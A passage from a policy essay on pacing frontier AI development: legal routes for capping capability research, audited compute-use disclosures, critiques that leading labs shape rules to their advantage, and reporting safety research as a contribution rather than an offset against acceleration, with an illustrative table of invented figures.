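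Delay also harms people. Amodei, who thinks AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. A limit that leaves chips idle would be hard to defend to people in that position. Moving compute to customers is easier to defend because it lets more people, including doctors and scientists, use existing models. It still delays anything that only a stronger model could do.

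Labs that agree among themselves to limit capability work may break antitrust law, which protects buyers from competitors who agree to hold back a product. Amodei calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they need government support. A legal requirement would avoid that problem, and Lifland and colleagues think the US government could impose one with little preparation. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog is more doubtful. No federal statute explicitly mentions compute allocation or capability caps, and the Supreme Court has ruled that the president cannot use an emergency powers law, one of the most likely substitutes, to impose peacetime tariffs.

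A law limiting capability work would still have to be enforced. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any limit on AI research needs audited reports of compute use, since a lab could otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Larsen and Dean propose publishing such reports every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that the lab says are not capability research.

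They admit their basic method would not stop a lab determined to cheat, which might use another company's chips or mislabel its work. With stronger auditing, they think the error could be about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a lab that reported 15 percent for capability research could be using 21 percent, and by Gan's formula its research would go about 18 percent faster. A cap would still work much better than no cap, as long as auditors had the access that stronger auditing requires.

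Critics also suspect the leading companies of writing rules for their own benefit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that all his proposals help Anthropic, which was ahead when he made them. Karpf argues that bank supervision works because governments impose it and can punish banks. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, says that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat" around the companies already there.

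The November proposals partly answer the charge that leading labs support limits to protect their own position. They would exempt companies well behind the frontier, let states pass stricter laws, and leave companies liable for harm even if they followed the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with the last two points, although he criticises Anthropic for racing in ways that make others race. Whom a limit helps depends on its details. A rule that makes every lab slow down by the same proportion would protect the leader's position. A waiting period for the most capable models would hold the leader back more, because labs further behind could keep using their best models. Anthropic's support for such a waiting period is some evidence against the charge, but governments should still not let any lab write the definitions.

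### Offsets as a last resort

Governments can use both limits and offsets. In environmental planning, the mitigation hierarchy sets an order: avoid harm, reduce what can't be avoided, repair the damage where possible, and offset only the rest. For example, a company that wants to build a road through a wetland first looks for another route. If there is none, it makes the road narrower and restores the ground its machines damaged. It can pay to create a wetland elsewhere only after taking these steps.

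A similar rule exists for carbon. Romm and colleagues report that a United Nations expert group told companies in 2022 to make urgent, deep cuts in their own emissions. Companies could then neutralise the remaining emissions, but only with permanent removals checked by a credible third party. The group advised against using voluntary-market credits to claim any progress towards net zero for the foreseeable future.

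Under this order, a lab would first ask which models it could do without, then slow its remaining capability work, and use safety research to offset only the acceleration that was left. The repair step has no real equivalent, because a lab can't undo acceleration. Deciding what a lab can't avoid is hard. A lab can say that competition leaves it no choice about speed, much as a road builder can exaggerate how bad the other routes are. Someone other than the lab would have to judge such claims, probably a regulator that could apply the same standard to the lab's rivals.

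### Reporting without cancelling

A contribution claim is more modest than an offset claim. A company says what it paid for and what resulted, without subtracting the benefit from its own harm. An airline would report that it spent $2 million protecting a forest, but wouldn't call its flights carbon neutral. Romm and colleagues recommend such claims for conservation, renewable energy and sustainable development, where the projects are worth funding but the credits are unreliable. Safety research is similar in that it is worth funding but would be unreliable as an offset.

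The table shows how one lab might report the same year in each way. The figures are invented and use the first section's exchange rate of one twentieth of a month per researcher-year.

| Part of the report | Mitigation hierarchy | Contribution claim |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided | We chose not to train one planned model, which lowered our acceleration from 3 months to 2 | We chose not to train one planned model |
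| Harm reduced | We moved compute from capability research to customers, which lowered it to 1.5 months | We moved compute from capability research to customers |
| Safety work | We paid for 100 researcher-years, of which 40 were extra. They cancelled 2 months, less half a month of leakage | We paid for 100 researcher-years, of which we think 40 were extra. Here are the projects and their results |
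| Remaining acceleration | None after offsets | Probably 1 to 3 months, which our safety work does not cancel |
| What an auditor would check | Every figure, including the exchange rate | Spending, staff, projects and the reasoning behind the estimates |

The first report gives the figure that people worried about acceleration most want, but its final zero is only as accurate as the exchange rate. If each researcher-year cancelled half as much acceleration, the lab would be a month short of a full offset. The second report doesn't depend on that rate, and an auditor could check most of it from payrolls, grant records and compute logs.

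Contribution claims have weaknesses too. A company may pay less if it can't say it has cancelled its harm, and a lab could advertise its 100 researcher-years of safety work without mentioning its capability acceleration. A regulator could prevent that omission by requiring labs to publish the acceleration estimate on the same page as the safety work.
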